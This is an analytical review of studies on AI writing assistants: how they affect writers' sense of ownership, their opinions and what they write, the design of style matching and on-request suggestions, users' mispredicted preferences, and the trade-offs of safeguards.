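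Interfaces also tend to stop marking the assistant's suggestions once the user approves them. In the editor that Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) built for their experiment in *Who Owns the Text?*, a suggestion is grey until the writer accepts it and then turns black like the rest of the text. A week later, she would have to rely on memory to tell which sentences were hers, and the participants in *The AI Memory Gap* were bad at that. An editor could keep a permanent record of accepted text, which would at least let her check.

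### Writing first

As a precaution, Mor Naaman writes down his own thoughts before consulting an AI. This could work by giving writers a record of what they thought, and by giving the assistant a text to preserve.

Röttger and colleagues found that when models rewrote a writer's own paragraph, they distorted readers' impressions of her less than half as much as when they had only her rating of a proposal. This suggests that working from the user's draft reduces how far the finished text shifts from her views.

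Doing more work beforehand may also help writers feel that a text is their own. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less ownership of texts they wrote with AI, and requiring them to write longer prompts restored some of that feeling. It is still unknown whether writing down an opinion first helps protect it. A test would randomly assign some people to write down their view before using a slanted assistant, then measure everyone's opinion again some weeks later.

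### Suggestions on request, in the writer's own style

If suggestions appear only when writers press a button, writers can finish thinking before they see one. This might prevent the reactive writing that Bhat and colleagues described, and so reduce both output shifts and attitude shifts.

Zhang and colleagues tested an editor of this kind in autumn 2025 with 176 university graduates. Each person wrote three texts of at least 200 words: a business email without help, a project proposal with ordinary suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", the same kind of system presented as a writing coach. Participants pressed a button to get a suggestion of at most one sentence from GPT-4o. A randomly chosen half had first supplied a writing sample. GPT-4o summarised the sample's style in five characteristics, such as tone and sentence structure, and was prompted to match them in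 its suggestions.

After each task, participants rated their effort and their sense of ownership, which covered how much the text felt like theirs, how responsible they felt for it, and how connected they felt to it. Two people and GPT-4o judged the text's quality. The table shows the differences on seven-point scales.

| Comparison | Ownership | Effort | Quality | Text taken from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
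| Ordinary suggestions, compared with no AI | −1.03 | −0.88 | −0.28 | 31% of the draft |
| Coach, compared with no AI | −0.85 | −0.91 | −0.18 (not significant) | 28% of the draft |
| Style matching, compared with none | +0.43 | +0.05 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) | 5 percentage points more |

The suggestions made writing easier but did not improve it, and writers felt the result was less their own. Calling the assistant a coach made little difference. The size of the loss in ownership is uncertain, because every participant wrote the email alone and the other two texts with AI. People may feel less attached to a project proposal than to an email even when they write both alone. That explanation works less well for the cover letter, which is normally the most personal of the three.

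The experiment doesn't show the button's effect because no participants received automatic suggestions for comparison. Participants took about 30% of their text from the AI, almost the same share as in Jakesch and colleagues' study, where suggestions appeared automatically. The tasks and models differed, but people evidently still use a substantial amount of AI text when they have to ask for it.

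Style matching was randomly assigned, so its effect is more certain. It restored a little under half of the lost ownership. Only the half of participants who got style matching supplied a writing sample, so part of the gain may come from knowing that the assistant had seen their writing. Giving some people suggestions based on a stranger's sample would test this.

Researchers have shown that style matching protects a writer's feeling of authorship, but not that it protects the writer's goal. A text can feel like one's own without expressing what one thinks. Zhang and colleagues noticed that suggestions without style matching sometimes sounded more confident than the writer's surrounding text supported, much like the drafts in Röttger and colleagues' study. They didn't measure changes in meaning or opinion, so it is unclear whether style matching reduced the exaggeration or only made it harder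 to notice. The heavy users in Abdulhai and colleagues' essay study could at least tell that the text didn't sound like them. An assistant that imitates the writer removes that clue, and writers with style matching accepted more AI text. If people infer their opinions from words they take to be their own, style matching could increase attitude shifts.

### People misjudge when they want help

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) found in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* that users can be wrong about when they want AI help. This is a problem for settings pages that let users decide when an assistant should offer help unasked. The study used descriptions of 16 imaginary emails that varied in urgency, the effort needed to reply, the sender's importance, and whether the message was routine. Fifty people who regularly deal with email at work each saw 15 pairs and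 chose the email in each pair for which they would rather have AI help.

Effort predicted these choices best. Its correlation with how often people wanted help was 0.60, while the correlation for urgency was about zero. Yet participants ranked urgency first among the four factors afterwards. Two-thirds mentioned it when they looked back on their decisions, although it had come up in only a fifth of the reasons they gave at the time. Someone who set an assistant to step in whenever a message was urgent would therefore get help with quick replies she would rather write herself.

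Lai and colleagues overstate this result when they call it a complete inversion of preferences. The average ranks for urgency and effort were 2.06 and 2.18, where 1 means most important, so participants considered them almost equally important. A rule based on stated priorities predicted 57.7% of the choices, and one based on people's behaviour predicted 61.3%, a difference of 27 out of 750 choices. A rule that weighted all four factors equally predicted 58.9%. The behavioural rule may also have had an advantage, since its weights apparently came from the same choices it was predicting. Participants also had no real emails to answer.

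The researchers recommend that assistants learn from what users do instead of what they say. In this experiment, behaviour was good evidence because no assistant had influenced it. Once an assistant is in use, its logs partly record its own effects, as with the woman whose letters were 90% formal. Even the better rule was wrong about nearly two choices in five. A button avoids both problems, because the user doesn't have to describe her preferences in advance and the assistant doesn't have to predict her choices. It won't help people who don't think to press it. The study measured only when people want help, so it doesn't show how any of these arrangements affects what they write or believe.

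### The case against heavy safeguards

Every safeguard makes the assistant somewhat less helpful. Zhang and colleagues' participants found writing almost a full point easier with suggestions, and interrupting them with questions and approval requests would cancel part of that gain. OpenAI warns of another problem, that too many confirmations for trivial actions could teach users to confirm everything automatically. If an assistant asked for approval of each of forty comma corrections in an essay, the user might also approve a change to the conclusion without reading it.

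These protections can also lower quality. Karpo and Chernodub's models missed more real mistakes when told to make only minimal edits, and fewer writers preferred the less extreme drafts that Röttger and colleagues selected. A strict limit on an assistant's influence on its users, like the budget Kanwal and Tran propose, could also stop it from helping someone change for the better.

Many people want more than they literally ask for. Someone writing in a second language may type "fix the grammar" and hope for natural phrasing, and an assistant that left every clumsy but grammatical sentence alone would serve them poorly. The student might be grateful to hear that her argument is weak. If she then finds better evidence and changes her mind about the conclusion, the assistant has influenced her opinion, but by giving her a reason she could examine and reject. Both companies' rules allow this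 because the assistant mentions the weakness and leaves the decision to her.

A lighter arrangement would vary the safeguard with the kind of change. In the 1970s, DWIM fixed near-certain typing errors immediately and asked the user about less certain matches. A modern editor could correct spelling without asking and check with the user only when an edit adds, removes or weakens a claim. It would need a better way to detect changed claims than the usual similarity scores.
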